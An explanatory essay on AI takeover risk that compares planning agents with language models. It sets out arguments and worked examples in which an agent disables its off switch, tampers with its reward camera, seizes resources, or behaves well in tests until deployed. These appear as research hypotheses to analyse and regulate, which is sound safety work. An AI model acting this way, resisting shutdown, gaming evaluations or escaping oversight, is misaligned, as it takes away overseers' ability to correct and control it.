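# Takeover risk compared: agents that plan over learned models and language models

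## What are the two kinds of AI, and what would count as a takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over people that those people did not grant and cannot take back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The likelihood of a takeover depends partly on how the AI works, and much of the argument concerns two designs. A planning agent, such as the game-playing program MuZero, uses a learned model of its environment to predict the consequences of possible actions, then chooses an action by comparing those predictions. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of human text and then usually train further.

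Researchers disagree about which design is more dangerous, and some draw opposite conclusions about the same basic design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the worst problems to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, a future general AI that uses reinforcement learning and plans with a model of the world, as he thinks brains do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI that plans with a model of the world because he thinks people could control it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what each kind of system computes.

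### What counts as a takeover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most of what goes wrong with AI today falls outside this definition because people can still undo it. The report also separates active loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose control. A takeover is the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much broader definition. It defines control in terms of setting and getting goals, so people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. A city that can no longer run its benefits office without a particular piece of software has arguably lost some control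 in that sense, although this isn't a takeover.

Takeovers could vary widely in size. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) traces a sequence from unintended power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion in damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a "possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". The definition doesn't require violence or control of the whole planet. If copies of an AI system controlled a country's power grid and nobody could remove them, that would count as a takeover.

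Milder behaviour can lead up to a takeover without being one. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives examples such as interfering with shutdown, resisting changes to its goals, and copying itself out of its developer's computers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. A rogue deployment that staff can find and switch off is a serious incident, but it is not a takeover.

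A takeover requires the ability, a motive or at least a tendency, and an opening that oversight fails to close, all at the same time. METR calls these means, motive and opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has nearly the same list, but its last item is that people must deploy the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. This difference matters for comparing designs because skill at evading a monitor is a property of the model, while the strength of the monitor and the number of passwords within reach depend on the people running it. All 13 models that Huang and colleagues scored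 were language models, so the scores don't show how a planning agent would compare.

"Motive" here means a tendency to steer towards some outcome and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. A bad motive can arise without anybody intending it. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in new situations, where it still competently pursues the learned goal. Either problem might matter more than it seems to if the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, serve many different goals. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

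### How a planning agent chooses

The central part of a planning agent is its world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward.

The agent receives an observation, say a camera image or a web page. An encoder network turns it into a state, a list of numbers meant to hold whatever matters for the task. For each candidate action, the world model predicts the next state and the reward that comes with it. The agent can feed that predicted state back in with a further action, and so imagine two steps ahead, or ten. It scores the imagined futures, takes the first action of the best one, observes what really happens, and starts again. Written out, it looks for the action sequence with the highest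 predicted sum of discounted rewards:

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the reward the world model predicts at step $k$, and $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many systems add a term $\gamma^H \hat v$, an estimate of all the reward beyond step $H$.

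With 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are about 10 trillion sequences of actions, so no practical agent tries them all. The main designs differ largely in how they avoid having to.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plans using three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a starting state. The second takes a state and an imagined action and returns a reward and a new state. The third takes a state and returns a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (how well things will probably go from here). Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of imagined moves, using these estimates to choose which moves to explore. It runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero draws its real move in proportion to how often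 the search visited each option. The policy is also trained on the search results, so the network gradually learns to predict which moves a search would favor. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. Its internal state does not have to resemble the board, because it is trained only to yield good predictions of policy, value and reward.

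Dreamer moves the planning into training. The version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe has a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that picks actions. All three learn at the same time. The world model learns from stored experience, while the actor and critic learn from imagined futures 16 steps long that the world model generates. The critic's targets follow this rule:

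$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big)$$

The return at step $t$ is the predicted reward plus a discounted mixture of the critic's estimate $v_t$ and the return computed one step later, with $\lambda$ setting the mixture. The flag $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, so an imagined future collects no reward after it ends. This is harmless in a video game, but if the episode ends because someone has switched the agent off, it can give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

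When Dreamer acts, its actor outputs an action without any search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, classes this as background planning and contrasts it with Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet, which used model-predictive control, planning afresh at each step. Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data, a task that takes many steps and gives very few rewards along the way. Its discount factor is 0.997, which gives a reward 1,000 steps away about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. Discounting matters to takeover risk because a long enough time horizon is one of the conditions for power-seeking that Carlsmith lists in a later essay on the alignment problem. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for computers it would need an hour to hack.

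LeCun's design turns the sign around and minimises a cost. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, proposes a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts states, and an actor that looks for the action sequence with the lowest total:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_k)$$

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs, which LeCun wants to be immutable, apply to every state along the way, and he hopes they will make the system safe by design. He also wants the system to plan at several levels. In his example, someone in a New York University office wants to get to Paris. The top level minimises distance to Paris and picks "taxi to the airport"; the level below uses distance to the airport as its cost and works out how to get down to the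 street and hail a cab. He would use RL only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic. Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, the full design was only a proposal when he gave the lecture.

### How a language model comes to act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

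$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over an enormous amount of text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. To produce text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Since people wrote most of the text, this amounts to imitation learning: training a system to output what a human would output in the same context. The loss contains no term for what happens in the world after someone reads the output.

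Later stages change that. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on answers that experts have written, which is more imitation. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe it simply: the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts its parameters to favour the good ones. In practice a second network usually learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then trains against that network's score $r$:

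$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ the answer. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from its imitation-trained starting point towards answers that score well.

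A computer can check some answers without a human rater, for example by running a program against tests or verifying a mathematical proof, as LeCun points out in the same conversation. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks as the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. At this stage the training signal no longer depends on whether a person would have written the answer that way.

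A language model needs a program around it to act in the world. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. The program passes the model the goal, some notes from earlier steps and a list of available tools. The model outputs text that includes a command, such as a web search. The program runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This loop resembles that of a planning agent, which also alternates between observing and acting, but a language agent doesn't need a separate component to predict the consequences of each command or add up rewards.

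### Booking the cheapest flight

Suppose someone with a budget of $600 asks each kind of system for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on 3 May, and the planning agent's reward is the number of dollars left in the budget when it books. The agent has a $420 fare on the screen, so it predicts a reward of 180 for booking now. Its world model also predicts that checking a second airport will let it book at $310 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.997, that plan is worth $290 \times 0.997^2$, or about 288, so the agent checks the second airport. With a discount factor of 0.7, the same plan would be worth only about 142, and the agent would take the first fare.

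If the page also offers a child's ticket at $150, and the world model predicts that the website will accept the booking, the plan to buy it scores 450 and wins. But the traveller is 43 and won't be able to board with a child's ticket. Nobody had taught the agent to do this or rewarded it for doing so. It found the plan by searching over predicted consequences, and chose it because the reward counted dollars but not whether the passenger could use the ticket. A guardrail cost on false passenger details would block the plan, provided someone had thought to include it.

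A language model that has only had next-token training might answer the same request with another traveller's question, because one question often follows another on web forums. After preference training, it is likely to do something helpful. Inside a language agent, it outputs a search command, reads the fares that come back and writes that the $310 one is cheaper. It is unlikely to choose the child's ticket, because people who write about booking flights seldom recommend buying one for an adult. But if the developers then train it by RLVR on thousands of simulated booking sites, with a checker that checks only the price and the date, any attempt that ends in a child's fare gets the full reward, and training makes such attempts more probable.

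Both systems can book the wrong ticket. The flaw in the objective affects the planning agent when it chooses a ticket, even in situations that never came up in training. It affects the language model earlier, through what training rewarded, unless the model works out the trick by reasoning during the booking.

### Where the division blurs

In a 2024 lecture, LeCun said that language models "can't plan their answer". One of his arguments was that if each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later can repair them. The second assumption fails for a model that checks its work and goes back to correct it. Two years later, LeCun made a narrower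 claim in a conversation with James Manyika. He said that there is no search in a "pure LLM", but that in some systems the language model produces many candidate sequences and a separate network picks the best. Manyika noted that some of these systems use Monte Carlo tree search. This is close to MuZero's method, with steps of reasoning in place of moves.

Each kind of AI can also use the other. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), a single-author survey, describes planning systems that use a language model to interpret their observations or set the high-level plan, and language agents that use a world model to simulate what would happen next.

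Planning can also happen inside the network, where no search is visible. Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the trained MuZero to a single simulation per move in Atari, which leaves the policy network to choose alone, and it still played well. They suggest that the raw policy had learned to internalise the benefits of search. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. In Go it helped much more, even at up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. A network that plays well without search might be running something like a search internally, or it might have stored good responses to familiar positions, and its scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

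The same uncertainty applies to language models, and it bears directly on takeover. Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking include that the system can search over plans, that this planning drives its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that its search turns up options that involve seizing power. An agent that searches at every step meets the first two by construction. Carlsmith notes that a language model might be able to plan while something else drives its output. He also thinks that this kind of agency could in principle arise from next-token training without any designer aiming for it.

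The labels "planning agent" and "language model" combine two questions that are better kept separate. The first is whether a system becomes competent by imitating people or by optimising results, meaning whether training rewards resemblance to human output or success at a task. (Both involve optimisation in some sense, since gradient descent trains nearly all of these networks.) This matters mostly for the system's motives and for whether its abilities can exceed what people have shown. The second question is whether planning happens in an explicit search that engineers can log and limit, or inside the network, which matters mostly for oversight.

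| System | Source of competence | Place of planning |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Optimisation of game results | Tree search at each move, partly absorbed by the network |
| Dreamer | Optimisation of predicted reward | Imagined futures in training; no search when acting |
| LeCun's design | Prediction of abstract representations of future states for the world model, optimisation for the actions | Search over action sequences at each step |
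| Language model after next-token training | Imitation | Inside the network, if anywhere |
| Language model after RLVR | Imitation, then optimisation of checked results | Inside the network and in its written reasoning |
| Language model with generate-and-select | Imitation, often with optimisation on top | Explicit search over candidate texts |

On both questions, a great deal of RLVR makes a language model less like the text predictor it started as and more like Dreamer, which also learned from results and acts without an explicit search. The language model still differs from Dreamer because it started from human text. If its developers kept a KL penalty, that may also keep it closer to the original text predictor.

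## Why might a planning agent try to take control?

Power over people would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and a planning agent picks whatever actions it predicts will best achieve its goal. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, applied to planning agents. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including people and their cities, into computers because it needs material to compute with, not because it hates anyone.

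The argument that a planning agent might try to take control doesn't assume that the agent has instincts. LeCun and several other researchers have objected that such fears come from treating AI systems as if they were human. They have a fair point about instincts, since people often want power for its own sake and a machine that has learned to play Go need not.

### An agent with an off switch

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. After each step there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off, and from then on it earns nothing. At the start it can disable the switch, which costs it 2, once. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its two options are worth

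$$V_{\text{leave}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (0.9\gamma)^k = \frac{1}{1-0.9\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{disable}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - 2$$

| Discount factor | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.833 (five sixths) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 98 |
| 0.997 (the value Dreamer uses) | 9.7 | 331 |

The agent adds up predicted rewards without any reference to survival, but there are more rewards to add when its off switch doesn't work.

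Whether the agent disables the switch depends heavily on its horizon. With a discount factor below five sixths, it leaves the switch alone. A hard limit on planning has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that adds up seven steps of reward leaves the switch alone, and one that adds up eight disables it. But an agent that searches only a few steps ahead can still have a long horizon if it also estimates the reward beyond those steps.

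Whether the agent disables its off switch also depends on what its world model contains. If nobody ever switched the agent off in training, the model may predict a reward of 1 per step forever, whatever the agent does. The agent then leaves the switch alone, because it expects a return of 100 if it does and 98 if it disables the switch. Or the model may predict shutdowns but not that the agent can prevent them, in which case disabling the switch would only lose 2 units of reward. If the model predicts both that shutdowns happen and that the agent can prevent them, then with a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the switch gives the higher expected return once the predicted chance of shutdown exceeds about 1 in 5,000 per step.

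Disabling an off switch isn't a takeover, since people could still unplug the machine or repair the switch. But the agent's reason for disabling the switch would also give it a reason to stop anyone about to do either.

### How many goals favour power?

The agent's behaviour in the example depended on its reward. An agent that earned 1 for being off and 0 for being on would leave the switch alone, or press it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory to address how many goals favour staying on. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state and the action. The paper examines what the best possible policy would do under different rewards.

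They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random rewards.

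Goals are hard to count because there are infinitely many of them, so Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider the different ways of assigning its rewards to states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being off gets the highest in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run avoids being switched off. With 1,000 possible end states, being off gets the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

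Their main theorem extends this to repeating cycles of states and to environments that involve chance. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller, provided that these outcomes share no states with the remaining ones. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing the score with an arbitrary reward. For most rewards, it is still best to avoid the ghost that would end the game.

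The theorem applies only to agents that act optimally in a finite world they fully observe, and the result about shutdown also requires that they care about average reward over unlimited time. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent moves to the best next state, so when rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere, a route gains no advantage from offering more options later. "Most" also means most shuffles of the rewards, with equal weight on each, whereas engineers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

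The result about shutdown also doesn't show by itself that an agent would try to take control. By the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to idle forever on any particular spot on the floor, and that isn't a bid for power. Shutdown is different because the robot can't come back from it, but nobody has proved that avoiding shutdown leads to takeover. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

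Later work relaxed the requirement of optimal play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision procedures that will pursue different outcomes when someone changes a setting, such as the goal. The extended result covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. A planning agent fits this description well, because the same search will look for ways to obtain whatever reward it is given. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most reward settings, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A planner might seem to meet that condition automatically, but whether it does is the main dispute discussed below.

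### Taking control of the reward

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about goals in general. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could end up with a specific goal, even if its designers knew exactly what they wanted. Michael Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

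He starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent doesn't start with a model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward. Two models fit everything it has seen. On the box model, which Cohen calls distal, the reward is the number on the box. On the camera model, which he calls proximal, the reward is the number that reaches the camera. Since both predict the past equally well, past data can't change their relative odds:

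$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{box}\mid \text{data})} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{data}\mid \text{camera})}{P(\text{data}\mid \text{box})}}_{=\,1} \times \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

Cohen first assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. He thinks any agent would need this ability to be very good at unfamiliar tasks. For example, to do well at a long series of new video games, playing each one 50 times, it would need to work out what earns points within a few runs of each game.

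Cohen then assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will seek information when it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. He has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't consider the box model vastly more plausible than the camera model before it has any evidence. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory in which a computer on a planet gives out reward when it registers a win. But the camera model adds very little complexity for an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras to do its job. One of the interviewers suggested covering the box a few times in training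 and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer camera model would still fit, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thought enough complications of this kind might make the camera model too complex for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to study this.

The agent must also be able to test the two models without giving up much reward, and it usually can. It can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and see which number it gets as its reward. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera model a probability of 1%, and the test means giving up 0.6 of reward. If the camera model is right, the agent can leave a card reading "1" in front of the camera and gain 0.4 at every later step. Over $N$ steps, the expected gain from the test is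 $0.01 \times 0.4 \times N$, which exceeds 0.6 once $N$ is over 150. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards won't run the test. If the agent gave the camera model a probability of one in a billion, as a chess program might, $N$ would have to exceed 1.5 billion.

When the agent runs the test, its reward matches the number on the paper, which rules out the box model. It could then maximize its reward by taping a card to the camera, or, as one interviewer asked, by changing a line of its own code. Cohen answers that people would notice and turn the agent off, so either trick would bring little reward in the long run. To keep its reward at the maximum, the agent has to take enough control that nobody can interfere.

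The remaining two assumptions are that some course of action would succeed in taking over, and that the agent is good enough to find it and beat people who are trying to stop it. Cohen thinks a takeover is probably possible for an agent with enough ways to act on the world. He adds that the agent could always use more energy to raise its chance of maximum reward from, say, $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, perhaps by building defences against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none to grow food.

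Cohen doubts that other AI systems could guard against a takeover. If the guards are also reward-maximising agents, the most capable agent can offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for doing nothing. An interviewer proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, but Cohen thought this would be unstable because any small advantage would decide the contest between them.

The argument is clearer than most in this field, and its weak points are easy to find. It assumes that a takeover is possible, which depends partly on the world's defences and not only on the agent's design. It also assumes that the agent plans over a long horizon, and Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way. Some remedies change the agent's objective. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes one against tampering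 with the reward function. But a broad world model and a long horizon would also make a planning agent useful, so companies will have reasons to build agents that meet these assumptions.

### Does search make an agent ruthless?

Byrnes thinks the problem goes well beyond cameras and reward signals. He made his case in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years or invent a new branch of science, since it could never do either by choosing actions at random. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. The AI could imitate people, which is how he thinks language models get nearly all their abilities. Or it could search for actions that lead to the outcomes it favours, which he calls consequentialism.

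Byrnes calls reinforcement learning and model-based planning "ruthless-ifiers", because they search for any available means of maximising an objective. If the objective is for a person to be happy, such an algorithm will search for whatever makes that most probable, which might be drugging the person by force. Similarly, the objective "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

These two examples have different causes. The forced drugging comes from the search itself, like the child's ticket in the flight example. If the objective leaves out consent, the planner will trade away any amount of it for a little more predicted happiness. The lying example starts with learning. If people can only punish the lies they catch, "don't lie" and "don't get caught" fit the training data equally well, as with Cohen's box and camera. The search then finds lies that nobody will catch.

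As evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind post on specification gaming. This supports the claim that planners and RL agents exploit gaps in an objective, but it is weaker support for the claim that every objective people could write would leave a gap big enough for a catastrophe. Byrnes doesn't think that planning always produces ruthlessness. In his view, human brains plan this way too, but evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts. So his "by default" partly means that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent of social instincts for an AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise states that people still don't know how to set an AI agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour.

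### Does the agent pursue reward at all?

"Reward is not the optimization target", a later post by Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem, bears on Cohen's argument. In an interviewer's summary on Hear This Idea, developers use reward to select between agents, and the agents need not pursue it. Suppose a breeder picks whichever of ten puppies does a trick best, breeds from it, and repeats this for many generations. The dogs get very good at the trick, but none of them has to know that anyone is selecting them. They have no reason to raid the cupboard, as a dog that works for treats might.

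Cohen replied that an agent facing a series of new video games has to treat something it observes, presumably the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also found it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He made an exception for narrow systems such as chess programs. A chess program plays the same way whether we say it believes reward comes from winning or just wants to win.

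A planning agent predicts a reward for every plan and takes the plan with the highest prediction, which at first seems to make it the worst case for Turner. But *Reward Function Design* points out that such a planner generally judges its plans with a learned value function, and doesn't consult the true reward until after it has acted. Training brings the value function close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in new ones, and an agent that comes up with inventive plans will often be in new situations.

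Suppose a cleaning robot plans with a learned reward predictor. It gets a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it has never covered its camera. When it evaluates a plan to cover the camera, the predictor might give a high score if it learned something like "no dirt in view", or a low one if it learned something like "the floor is clean". In the second case, the robot will clean the floor and leave the camera alone, so Turner is right about this robot even though it explicitly maximises predicted reward.

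That may not last if the robot keeps learning. If a sock falls on the camera and the rewards keep coming, the next update shifts the predictor towards "no dirt in view". If the robot also runs experiments when they're worthwhile, as Cohen assumes, it could cover the camera itself to see whether the rewards continue. So Turner's reply works best for systems that act from a trained policy without searching, and for planners whose reward predictor learned the right thing and then stopped learning. It works worst for planners that keep learning and investigate where their reward comes from, which are also the agents Cohen and Byrnes worry about most.

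Even where Turner is right, a planning agent can still have a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot that values clean floors and plans years ahead can predict that there will be fewer clean floors if someone switches it off. Turner's reply is therefore a much stronger objection to the argument about reward tampering than to the one about instrumental convergence.

### What game-playing programs show

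AlphaZero and MuZero plan very well, and neither has tried to take over anything. If planning leads to a drive for power, we might expect the best planners to show some sign of it.

Game-playing agents seek something like power within their games. A chess program keeps its options open and protects its king because both help it win. But its only actions are legal moves, and nothing in MuZero's training pushes its world model to represent the computer it runs on or the person who can turn it off. In the switch example, such a program is the agent that sees 100 on one side and 98 on the other. Cohen makes the related point that it's hard to see how a program could test a theory about the outside world by moving pawns. Byrnes is happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design chips.

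So the theory predicts that game-playing programs will be harmless, and their record is consistent with it. But the record isn't evidence for the theory, since someone who rejected the whole argument would have expected the same thing. It does show that planning alone isn't enough to make an agent try to take control. The agent also needs a world model broad enough to include people and off switches, actions that can affect them, and a horizon long enough to make interfering worthwhile. LeCun's proposed systems would need much of this to be useful outside games, so the safety of game-playing programs is little evidence that those systems would be safe.

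### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, applies the argument to policy. It proposes that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the central example. The definition doesn't specify the goal. Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that some agents that fit the definition would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of how to build them.

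Why not build them and test them? A test that gives a very capable agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, because the agent might succeed. A test with a fake chance only works if the agent can't tell that it's fake. If it can tell, it has a good reason to behave well until it is out in the world. Cohen pictured years of published papers showing that the trick works on the most advanced agents of the day, none of which would be relevant to the first agent that saw through it. Failing such a test would still be informative. A pass is the result that nobody could rely on, and it's the one a developer would need before releasing the agent. (Inspecting the agent's plans directly might help, but that's a different kind of test.)

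As part of the proposed ban, Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, along with mandatory reporting. Regulators can't directly measure whether an agent could escape control, so in the podcast Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating how much computing power it would take to train an agent with them. He called this crude and accepted that it would stop some harmless systems. He would relax the rules once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

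Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, agrees about the danger but thinks training compute is the wrong measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about $4 \times 10^{25}$. But much of an agent's ability to reason and plan can come from computation it does while running, such as tree search, which a training threshold misses. That computation is also difficult to measure, because copies of an agent can search in parallel, an agent can store the results of one run for use in another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear line between training and running.

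Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience has shown that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators may allow sequences of $T$. People observe how those go before allowing $T+1$. This approach is appealing because an agent's actions are easy to record, whereas nobody can fully observe the state of the world they affect. It also directly limits a planner's opportunity to take control, without anyone needing to know its goal.

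The rule relies on each action being harmless and easy to check, which seems doubtful for agents that write code, since one action could start a program that runs for a month. Short sequences might also be poor evidence about long ones if an agent's plan only brings its benefit late. In the switch example, the agent gets more reward over seven steps by leaving the switch alone, but more over eight by disabling it. Osogami's step-by-step approach would keep the jumps small, but someone still has to judge at each stage whether the good behaviour so far is real, which brings back the testing problem.

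The two proposals also treat language models differently. Osogami's limit would apply to any agent that acts on its own, whether it runs on a language model or searches over a world model. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects even a very capable imitator would not use its abilities for radically superhuman activities.

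## Is a system that imitates human text safe?

A language model trained only to predict the next token outputs what a person would probably write next, and people don't usually take over the world. Cohen and Hutter (2025) develop this observation into an argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Both are concerned about other kinds of AI, and expect a reward-maximising planner to seize control of its own reward.

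Cohen and Hutter write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would go on to let everyone die. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training discourages such differences, because the loss goes up whenever the model gives a low probability to what the person really did. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from an imitator needs a careful story in which every step is plausible.

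An imitator makes mistakes while it learns, and one mistake can lead to very different events. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts out knowing nothing but can ask the human demonstrator for help, which it does less often as it learns. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability with the imitator acting stays below a certain bound. A takeover would presumably be unlikely with the demonstrator acting, so the bound would apply to it. But the theorem describes a more careful imitator than ordinary language models, which have no demonstrator to ask for help.

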